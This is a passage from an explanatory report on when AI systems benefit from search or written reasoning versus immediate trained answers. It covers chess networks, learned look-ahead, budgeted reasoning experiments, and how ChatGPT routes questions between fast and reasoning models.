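Chess is far too large to solve this way. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess program's search they could train into a network. They took 10 million games between people on Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of about 24 years of continuous computation. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores.

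To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted score. So it still compares options, but it doesn't explore the opponent's replies. The largest network solved 95.4% of the test puzzles. Memorized positions can't explain this success, since only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data.

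The study's best-known result is the network's grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating was only 2299 against other programs there and in the researchers' own tournament, and this is the better figure for comparing it with programs that search. In the tournament, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, which supplied the network's training scores, reached 2711. At those ratings, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. Doubling the network's size from 136 million parameters added only about 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues suspect that closing the gap may take better designs or training methods instead of larger networks.

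The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Each played in three ways, with its network choosing a move directly, evaluating the position after each possible move, or guiding a search of 400 simulations.

| Program | Network chooses directly | Network evaluates the position after each move | Network with 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
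| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Without search, Leela's network was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's. Search added 566 points to Leela and 693 to AlphaZero, so about three quarters of the network's advantage remained when both programs searched. If better training made search unnecessary, search should have added much less to Leela. The two programs differ in many ways besides the quality of their networks, and further points are harder to gain near perfect play because draws become more common. Even so, the comparison gives little support to the idea that search soon stops mattering.

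Better training replaced the weaker program's search. Leela's network, evaluating only the position after each move, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with its 400 simulations. But adding search still improved Leela, cutting its failure rate on the test puzzles from 11.4% to 0.4%.

Chess programs without search had not caught up by late 2025, when *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) named Stockfish 17, which uses search, as the strongest chess program. Stockfish also relies on training, because it judges positions with a small, fast network. In version 16, that network had learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish. As in AlphaGo Zero, results from earlier searches helped train the network that guides new ones.

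A trained network can sometimes correctly evaluate a chess position that search handles badly. In a *fortress*, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. A search may look many moves ahead and still wrongly evaluate the position as a win for the side with more pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a network designed to play well rather than to imitate a search program. In one fortress position, the network found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the game as level. This is a single example, but it suggests that training can do more than approximate a search.

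### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A network that plays without a separate search may still look ahead within a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Without the rook move, the knight move just loses a piece. A network that looks ahead should therefore have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

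The researchers searched for this information by changing the position slightly so that the winning idea no longer worked, then running the network on both versions. They copied the network's internal numbers for one square from the altered version into its run on the original. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the right first move, the original numbers for that square had carried information the network needed. At one stage of the calculation, replacing the numbers for the square of the *later* move had an effect large enough to reduce that probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square the first move goes to, the most important of the other squares had an effect less than a third as large on a logarithmic scale.

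They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of this part's numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, reduced the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. Finally, they trained a simple program to read some of the network's internal numbers. It identified the best move two turns ahead, counting each player's move as a turn, 92% of the time.

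Jenner and colleagues selected these 22,500 puzzles from 900,000 by choosing those that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, so the puzzles are not typical chess positions. They say the results prove that learned look-ahead exists, but they don't claim that the network uses it in every position.

Search means comparing several possibilities, so looking ahead along one line isn't quite search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network does consider several lines and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it looked ahead varied greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on puzzles that the network had "forgotten" (the paper's term). It found that preferences learned in training can override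 the look-ahead, so a wrong move doesn't prove that the network failed to look ahead.

Language models can plan ahead too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented words the line might end on, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to another rhyme. So the model had already chosen an ending and was writing towards it, although nobody had asked it to plan and it had not written a plan down.

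Training evidently gave these networks both stored answers and short procedures for working out an answer to each new case. By this report's definitions, a single pass of Leela's network can therefore be both a trained response and a brief deliberation. It still differs from an ordinary search in how long it can continue. Leela's network has 15 layers, each using the results of the one before, so a pass can carry out only a limited chain of steps, while a separate search can continue for as long as there is time.

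### How far language models get without writing

The same limit applies to a language model that has to answer at once. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured it with a puzzle that resembles a railway map. Several lines of equal length leave a central station. The model gets a list of which stations are neighbours and has to name the first station on the way from the centre to a given terminus. All the lines look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the whole route, and each additional station adds a step.

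The researchers trained models on lines of one length and told them only whether their final answers were right. A tiny network with 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o learned to handle five. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, but it handled seven steps after seeing some examples, with its written reasoning turned off. The pass mark was low, since a model only had to do better than guessing for at least one number of lines.

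Models seem to have more difficulty discovering the method than carrying it out. No model learned from six-step problems alone, but models that had learned to solve five-step problems could then solve some with up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks solved problems of at least 15 steps after training on a mix of short and long ones. When they instead trained a model to write down each step as it worked back from the terminus, it solved 20-step problems after only 20 rounds of adjustment.

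Ordinary training on text also teaches this kind of silent reasoning slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to give a person's birth year, which required first identifying another person. Most models that scored at least 99% on one-step questions did little better than guessing on these two-step ones. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

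Many questions don't need a long chain of steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three models to 32 tokens per answer, too few to write out much reasoning. The models still scored between 68% and 95% on two multiple-choice tests, where knowing the relevant facts is often enough.

The most capable models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. Researchers measure this ability by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

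A wider set of tests gives a similar but much less certain figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) used 31 sets of short-answer questions and told Astra to give its answer as the first token. Too few of the questions were hard enough to show where Astra fails. The estimate was 2.5 hours from the real tests alone, and 19 minutes after the researchers added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

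A 50% success rate is too low for most purposes. With the same imaginary tasks included, Astra succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person only about a minute and a half. A user who needs reliable answers therefore has reason to let the model write out its reasoning even on tasks of a few minutes.

Scores also varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Answering at once, Astra got 100% in arithmetic, 89% on a set of difficult science questions, 78% on chess puzzles and 77% on competition mathematics. It followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. But it solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles (number grids with arithmetic clues). People usually solve these by trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it doesn't fit. Astra's results suggest that such trial and error is still hard to fit into a single pass. The time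 a person needs is only a rough measure of difficulty here, because a person may spend half an hour on calculations that a network does in parallel, and a few minutes on a chain of steps that it can't do in parallel.

Some of Astra's success may come from computation that leaves no written trace. When the researchers added 500 tokens of counting to the end of each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The counting contained no information about the problem, but it gave the network more positions at which to calculate before answering. The counting made little or no difference on several other tests, and lowered the score on one.

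There are also reports that Astra is a *looped transformer*, a network that sends its internal results through the same layers several times. The technology website Sify, summarizing AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's analysis of these reports, says there is no public confirmation that looping explains why Astra's reasoning is harder to observe. If the reports are right, a pass through Astra could contain a longer chain of steps than its number of layers suggests. Part of what looks like a better trained response would then be additional deliberation inside the network.

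### Does better training leave less to deliberate about?

Training can replace deliberation on problems of a fixed difficulty. The tests without written reasoning suggest that Astra can immediately answer many questions that earlier models had to work through. OpenAI found that, at the medium effort setting, Astra's written reasoning was also substantially shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Hex on a small board is the extreme case, because after enough training, search no longer improves play.

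On harder problems, written reasoning still helps a lot. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model whose users can set how much it reasons. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, removing more than a quarter of its errors, but made its answers about two and a half times as long. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the average answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400.

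Astra can solve much harder problems than those it can answer immediately. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, presumably with reasoning allowed. Without reasoning, the model missed nearly a quarter of ordinary competition problems. The two tests are too different to measure exactly how much reasoning helps, but it evidently helps the model where its immediate answers fail.

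Models' ability to answer without reasoning may recently have improved faster than their ability with reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the time horizon of models that can reason and use tools had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would have taken more than 13 months, but the two OpenAI models came out less than six months apart. However, this compares a single jump in mathematics with a trend measured mainly on software tasks, and METR's estimate dates from January 2026, so the trend with reasoning may also have sped up since then.

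Written reasoning would still be useful even if immediate answers kept their lead, because each written step comes from a pass through the network. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two inference steps per pass could, in principle, reason twice as far in the same number of written steps. AlphaGo Zero and Leela similarly benefited when better networks guided their searches. Van Opheusden's human players also planned further ahead as they got better at recognising patterns.

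The experiments therefore suggest that training shifts deliberation towards harder problems more than it reduces the value of deliberation in general. How much deliberation remains depends on which problems the system gets. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, an older model can answer 60 at once, needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each of 30 others, and needs 30,000 for each of the last 10. It deliberates on 40 problems and uses 360,000 tokens. A newer model that can also answer the middle 30 at once deliberates on only 10 problems but uses 300,000 tokens. The number of problems that need deliberation falls by three quarters, but the number of tokens used falls by only a sixth. If users then bring the newer model two more of the hardest problems, it will use as many tokens as the older one did.

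## Experiments: whether AI systems choose well when to think

A model that can answer most questions immediately has to recognise the few that need more thought. It also has to judge which of those to give up on, because the tokens it uses on one question are not available for another. A student in a timed exam faces the same choice, and will do badly if she spends the whole hour on the first hard problem, however well she knows the subject.

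### An exam with one budget for all the questions

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with each problem's points printed beside it. The model had a single allowance of reasoning tokens for the whole exam and was asked to earn as many points as possible. It could take the problems in any order, skip some and come back to others. It gave its final answers in a separate turn, so writing them down used none of the allowance.

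Five of the models were open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which the researchers ran themselves. The other two, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and V4 Pro, were stronger. The researchers put together 50 sets of questions for each exam length, then reused each set with the order and point values of the questions changed, to separate the effects of position, difficulty and value.

They then measured how closely the models' behaviour followed each of these. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, −1 means that they are exact opposites, and 0 means that they have no relation. "Effort" is the number of tokens a model wrote about a question, which the researchers estimated from the question labels in its reasoning.

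| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of work and printed order | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Effort and place in the printed order | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly answered the questions in order, and the longer the exam, the more they neglected the later ones. The points listed beside each question had almost no effect on how they divided their effort. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing a budget perfectly can be very hard, but taking the points into account is easy.

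The figures for difficulty are harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues take the falling correlation as a sign that the models did not judge difficulty in advance and kept going once they had started a hard question. But the falling correlation could equally reflect good judgement, since a sensible student who is short of time also spends less of it on hard questions by skipping them.

Similarly, skipping questions isn't a mistake if there are too few tokens for all of them. The five smaller models did substantial work on 4 of the 5 questions (80%) in the short exams and 8 of the 20 (40%) in the long ones. V4 Flash worked on fewer than 5 of the 20.

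The researchers therefore checked whether the models had picked the right questions. They gave each model every question separately, with a limit of 40,960 tokens, and recorded how many tokens it used and whether its answer was right. They could then rank the questions by points per token. For example, a question worth 5 points that takes 500 tokens is a better choice than one worth 12 points that takes 3,000.

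In one set of ten-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped 59% with the best choices by this ranking, the same as random picking would give. They overlapped 76% with the questions printed first. Nearly a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong even with the large allowance. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models chose badly, because it accounts for what each model could solve.

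On long exams, models did better with a fixed rule than with a shared token budget. When the researchers gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens, all seven models scored higher on the 20-question exams, by 5 percentage points on average. On the five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher with the shared budget. Separate prompts also keep the other questions from distracting a model, so not all of the 5 points came from the equal split.

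The stronger models' scores fell the most when the exam was badly ordered. When easy questions earned the most points and came first, answering in the printed order was close to ideal. The researchers then put the hard questions first and changed nothing else. V4 Flash and V4 Pro still largely worked from the top, and their scores fell by 16 and 19 percentage points on average. Most of the smaller models lost little. The largest of them, Qwen3-32B, tended to start near the end, so a model doesn't have to follow the printed order.

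Asking for a plan helped only partly. When the prompt told the smaller models to plan how they would divide the tokens, they spread them more evenly and worked on 54% of the questions in the long exams instead of 40%. But they followed the printed order almost as closely as before, and their effort had even less to do with how many points a question was worth.

Four of the models also took exams on predicting the output of short computer programs, and they answered the questions almost exactly in the printed order. The budget of 3,000 tokens was enough for about three questions. Asking the models for a plan made hardly any difference here, presumably because they had few tokens to spread across the questions.

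### Training models to choose

Researchers usually test reasoning models on one question at a time, which hides this weakness. Several groups have tried to train models to use their tokens better, and most also started with single questions.

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward. They scored each piece of written reasoning by how much more probable it made the right answer, minus a charge for its length:

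reward = ln(probability of the right answer with the reasoning ÷ probability without it) − 0.1 × ln(number of tokens)

Suppose reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%. The first term is then 1.39. The reward is 0.93 if the reasoning takes 100 tokens and 0.79 if it takes 400. On an easier question, where 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability only from 90% to 95%, the reward is −0.41, and the model would have done better to answer at once.

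For each question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. Of those that led to the right answer, the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. They trained the model on the reasoning they kept, then repeated the process. This teaches the model how long to reason on each kind of question, so it never calculates the reward when it is in use. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people learn this choice in a similar way.

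They tried this on three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, using questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The models wrote 20% to 27% fewer tokens than models that had learned from all correct reasoning regardless of length, and were about as accurate. Llama-3-8B got 64.4% of the questions right with an average of 96 tokens, compared with 63.9% and 120 tokens. However, models wrote less on easy questions under every method compared, including simple prompting, so the average saving doesn't prove that training improved their ability to tell which questions were easy.

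In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) made the choice visible by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model begin every response with one of three words. These commit it to answering as quickly as possible, reasoning briefly or reasoning at length. In training, a correct quick answer earned up to 1.3 points and a correct brief one up to 1.2, but both rewards shrank with every token. A correct long answer always earned 1 point. Among correct answers, quick ones therefore earned the most points up to about 800 tokens, brief ones from there to about 3,000, and long ones beyond that.

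A model trained this way tends to settle on a single mode. If one mode gets slightly more reward at first, the model uses it more often, improves at it with practice, and soon stops trying the others. Kassenaar and colleagues prevented this by counting quick and brief answers as wrong if they exceeded a fixed length, and by slightly favouring whichever mode the model was underusing.

On a standard set of competition problems, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the original, while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. It used 76% fewer tokens on primary-school word problems, but only 12% fewer on a much harder competition, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning. Part of the reduction came from training in general, since a model trained only to reason at length also gave shorter and slightly more accurate responses. A fairer comparison is with models trained for a single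 mode, which would have needed 27% more tokens on the competition problems to match the accuracy of the model that could choose.

The answers with the most reasoning were the least accurate. The model had learned to save long reasoning for hard problems, so this is the same pattern as in tournament chess, where the slowest moves are often the worst.

An earlier attempt with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and when the model couldn't solve a puzzle, more tokens didn't help. Long reasoning never changed the result, so the model couldn't learn when to use it. To learn that, a model needs training problems on which the choice matters.

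Choosing better when to think can also increase token use. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that penalises length more heavily on problems that the original model usually solved. The trained model, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56% of the problems in a hard competition within three attempts, up from 46%, with 28% fewer tokens. On a set of easier word problems, it solved 85.7% instead of 79.4%, but used an average of 1,052 tokens instead of 590. Whether those extra tokens are worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be for the user.

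Only one of these training studies addresses the problem of the exam. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters exams of three problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for the whole exam. The model had to take the problems in order but could skip any of them. Before each problem, it either announced that it would skip it or predicted whether the solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512.

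The researchers first had the model attempt many problems several times each. They labelled each correct solution with the number of tokens it took, and labelled a problem as one to skip if every attempt had failed. After training on these labels, the model practised on whole papers. It earned a point for a problem only if both its answer and its predicted length were right.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the model on papers that put harder problems first, with only 512 tokens. Its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 685 billion parameters, scored 0.49. With 1,024 tokens, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini scored 1.27 and the trained model scored 1.12, so the trained model's advantage depended on a very tight token limit.

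Some of the gain came from learning to solve problems in fewer tokens. The trained model scored 1.08 and the original 0.55 even when the same problems ran from easy to hard, which made working from the top a good strategy. The effect of problem order is a better measure of how well a model chooses which problems to work on. With 512 tokens, putting harder problems first lowered the original model's score by 73% and the trained model's by only 14%.

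Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a second model to supervise an unchanged reasoning model. At the end of a paragraph of reasoning, this 4-billion-parameter controller reads the text so far and selects one of four options: let the reasoner continue, make it more concise, have it skip to the essentials, or have it finish. The controller never contributes to the solution. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, average accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points and the reasoning became 53% shorter. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner that was not used in the controller's training, the reasoning was 46% shorter but no more accurate. The controller's reward counted only the reasoner's tokens, so a full account would also have to include the controller's own computation.

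The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, as the controller, without training it for the job. Average accuracy was 7.6 points lower than with the small trained controller, and the reasoning was slightly longer. Together with the exam results, this suggests that being good at solving problems does not automatically make a model good at judging when to stop, and that even a small model can learn this skill.

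These results come almost entirely from small models, and it is uncertain how far they extend to the best ones. Three of the trained models have 1.5 billion parameters and none has more than 8 billion, while companies now sell much larger models that choose how much to reason. Small models tend to be wordy, which leaves more reasoning to cut. Most of the tests are also mathematics problems with a single answer that a program can check.

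### When an agent should plan again

At every step of a long task, an agent can continue with its current plan or stop to make a new one. Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, argue that it should plan only if the expected improvement outweighs both the computation and the instability that comes from planning too often. An agent in a game might start towards a key, decide after three steps to look for food instead, and then turn back for the key, making no progress even if each plan is reasonable.

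The instability means constant planning could be a mistake even if it took no extra computation. It may also help explain why, on a demanding set of games, models that reason before every action did only slightly better than models that act at once. Paglieri and colleagues trained agents to make a plan, carry it out and replan only when necessary. These agents did better than agents that didn't plan. The building firm faced a similar trade-off when deciding how often to retrain its estimating program, because a plan, like the program, becomes less accurate as circumstances change.

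### A separate module that chooses between fast and slow

In the agents that Paglieri and colleagues trained, the same model does the task and chooses when to think. SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) uses a separate module to choose. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested SOFAI on small grids, where it had to find its way to an unknown goal. Some squares and moves carried a hidden penalty of 50 points, and every move lost it 4 points.

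A fast solver always proposes a move first, based on what has worked before. The module accepts the move if the fast solver has a good record and the route is going about as well as usual. Otherwise, the module considers using the slow solver, which weighs the possible moves against each other in several steps. The module estimates how much better the slow solver's move would be and compares this with the share of the remaining time that the slow solver would need. Because of the first check, the module doesn't have to make this comparison at every move.

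With one version of the fast solver, which moved at random a quarter of the time, the results were:

| System | Average time per route | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 milliseconds | −453 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 milliseconds | −208 |
| SOFAI | 70 milliseconds | −122 |

SOFAI was faster than the slow solver and scored better. As it gained experience, it used the fast solver more and the slow one less, a shift like the one in rats as their training goes from moderate to extensive. When the researchers set the system to avoid risk more, it used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22% and broke about half as many rules. Kool's human players also planned more when the stakes rose, but they learned this from a signal, and SOFAI likewise relied on the researchers to set how much risk to avoid.

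The advantage in quality disappeared in a further test with three penalised moves instead of four, where the slow solver alone scored −40. SOFAI matched this only with the version of the fast solver that never moved at random. With the others it scored between −104 and −430, although it was usually faster. The module evidently accepted too many poor moves. Scores also varied greatly between routes in both tests, so the finding that a combination can beat deliberation alone needs more evidence.

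*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that makes complete plans for tasks such as stacking blocks. A language model is the fast solver, and a conventional planning program is the slow one. The combination did better than the language model alone on every measure. One of the planning programs needed no help on simple tasks but ran out of time on harder ones, where a quick plan from the language model was useful. The module's job is easier here because a program can check whether a plan reaches its goal without finding a better one.

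### Giving the choice its own stage

An AI agent may need hundreds of model runs to produce a proof or a large program, and after each run it has to decide what to do next. *Thinking Before Thinking*, a study from Meta (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), compared two ways of making these decisions. In both, a controller assigns work to other copies of the model, called workers. One controller makes each decision in a single step, using the whole history of the task. The other goes through four stages. It updates a short summary of what the work has established, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and writes instructions for the workers.

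Suppose a proof looks sound except for one unchecked step. The controller can have a worker check that step, have another worker repair it, or start a different proof. It lists its options without considering the budget, so that it doesn't overlook a valuable idea that needs a lot of compute. Its own calls to the model count against the same limit as the workers' calls.

The researchers used three leading models of the time, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write proofs, solve visual puzzles, follow long chains of reasoning and reconstruct computer programs. With the largest budgets, the four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The average gain was about 4 percentage points on each kind of task, though individual gains ranged from 0.4 to 9.2 points.

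With small budgets, the extra stages could lower the score. When Opus 4.8 had 400 calls to reconstruct a program, the four-stage controller scored 56.6% and the simple one 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the four-stage controller scored 67.2% and the simple one 65.3%. Good's accounting would predict this, because the controller has more chances to benefit from a better decision in a longer task.

The simple controller often stopped too soon. With GPT-5.5, it used only about 18% of its 1,200-call budget. But working longer wasn't enough by itself. With Opus 4.8, it doubled its calls as the budget grew but gained less than three points.

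A separate controller can also judge work better than the worker that did it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs, its workers gave a correct proof a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one only 55% of the time, little better than chance. The controller ranked them correctly 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with the other two models. Dahal and colleagues changed several things at once, including the stages, the short summary and the use of stored notes, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

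### Why a model might choose experiments well and exam questions badly

Some models already choose very well what to compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. This is surprising because other models can't take account of the points printed on an exam.

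One possible reason is that Opus 5.5 is far more capable than most of the models that took the exam, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the exam results don't show that stronger models choose better, since V4 Flash and V4 Pro followed the printed order at least as closely as the smaller models did on average. No model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google took the exam, so the best models may already have overcome the problem.

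The tasks also differ. In TasteVal, the task is to choose what to compute, and the model can reason about it in writing at any length. In the exam, a model has to interrupt a half-finished solution to consider whether its tokens would be better used on another question. The prompt stated the budget at the start, but the model, unlike both of Meta's controllers, had no running count of what was left as it wrote.

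Meta's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the setup, because it kept the models and the workers the same. Adding a separate control stage brought modest gains, which give no reason to think that the setup alone could make a poor chooser better than experts. Only asking for a plan, as Fan and colleagues did, changed the models' priorities even less.

Part of the contrast may arise because Fan and colleagues compared models with an ideal choice of questions, while Jaffe and Sherburn compared a model with people. If an expert makes good use of 20% of her computation and Opus 5.5 makes good use of 46%, the model is 2.3 times as efficient but still wastes more than half. No people took the token exam, so nobody knows how they would have compared. Efficiency at experiments also doesn't show whether a model can pick projects worth doing, which is hard to score. In a benchmark of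 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the choice marked as correct only 77% of the time.

The task and the setup probably explain much of the difference, but the present evidence can't separate their effects from differences between the models. A direct test would be to give Opus 5.5 the 20-question exam twice, once in its original form and once with a running token count and a separate step for choosing the next question. The likely explanation would be the model if it chose well both times, and the setup if it chose well only the second time.

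## Observation: how AI products divide the work

A researcher testing when models should think can set the budget and grade the answers. In a commercial product, users also have to wait for the answer, and the company that pays for the computation often isn't the one harmed if the answer is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have each repeatedly changed how their products choose between quick answers and written reasoning, and have published some of their reasons.

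### ChatGPT's router

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users chose a model from a menu, and few free users chose one that reasoned before answering. On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that made this choice for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The router based its choice on the kind of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the tools needed, and whether the user explicitly asked for more thought. OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct.

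Two of those three signals come from users' reactions. People notice a long wait but may never find out that a quick answer was wrong, so a router trained on their reactions could learn to use too little reasoning. The third signal, measured correctness, helps only where somebody can check the answer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave shortly after GPT-5 launched. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures count people, so the share of messages sent to reasoning models was probably lower.

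The increase doesn't show which level of reasoning use was right. Free users may have been missing out on reasoning that would have helped them, or the router may have made them wait for reasoning they didn't need. OpenAI also released new models on the same day, which may have led some Plus subscribers to select reasoning themselves. The Decoder noted at the time that some users suspected the router was meant to send expensive requests to cheaper models. The router could have done this and still increased the overall use of reasoning, if it gave less reasoning to people who would have asked for it but more to people who never had.

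On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give maximising choice as the reason, and the company told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat. According to The Decoder, a source familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning could take minutes. Reasoning also cost OpenAI more. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggests that the company was counting on many people not checking which model they had.

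These explanations could all be true even if the router picked exactly the questions on which reasoning improved the answer. It could still have driven away people who preferred a worse answer in five seconds to a better one in two minutes.

The removal may not have fully ended automatic reasoning for free users. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model that could decide to reason a little before answering. Willison explains in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that the router still chose between models, so ChatGPT was deciding in two places whether to reason. If the next fast model kept this ability, free users lost only the router's decision.

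Better training also made the router less necessary for one kind of conversation. During 2025, OpenAI used a reasoning model for conversations in which a user showed signs of acute distress. In October it updated the fast model, judged that the new version handled these conversations just as well, and began sending them there to give people a quicker response. Training the fast model well is especially valuable here because both a mistake and a delay could do harm.

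### How ChatGPT chooses in late 2026

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it to a settings menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that many users had found the system opaque. On 14 September, OpenAI retired it for these plans too, except where ChatGPT switches models for safety.

Most people now set the amount of thinking themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, updated in December 2026, lists five levels: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Plus subscribers can choose levels up to High, and more expensive plans include the rest. Free and Go users get quick answers from a smaller model called Luna, with a Think button for harder questions. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who reach their weekly limit on the strongest model automatically get an older one at Medium. The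 amount of reasoning a question gets therefore depends partly on what the user pays and how much they have already used that week.

OpenAI planned in 2025 to combine its fast and reasoning models, and did so for Plus and Pro subscribers in August 2026. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that one model would give both instant and more considered answers. Subscribers no longer have to choose between the two models, but they still use a slider to choose how much the model thinks.

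Some automatic choices remain:

- On Business plans, ChatGPT can add reasoning while Instant is selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that this may use up the user's reasoning allowance.
- On Enterprise and Edu plans, Instant no longer switches to a higher level, except in workspaces that an organisation has set up for medical questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* adds that older models may still redirect requests for safety or personal finance features.
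- In spoken conversations, a fast voice model can pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.
- For common factual questions, such as what the Seven Wonders of the World are, ChatGPT may use an answer it already has ready. These answers take no account of the user's earlier chats.

Mistakes about medicine, money and safety can be serious, so OpenAI seems to have kept automatic switching partly where the stakes are high.

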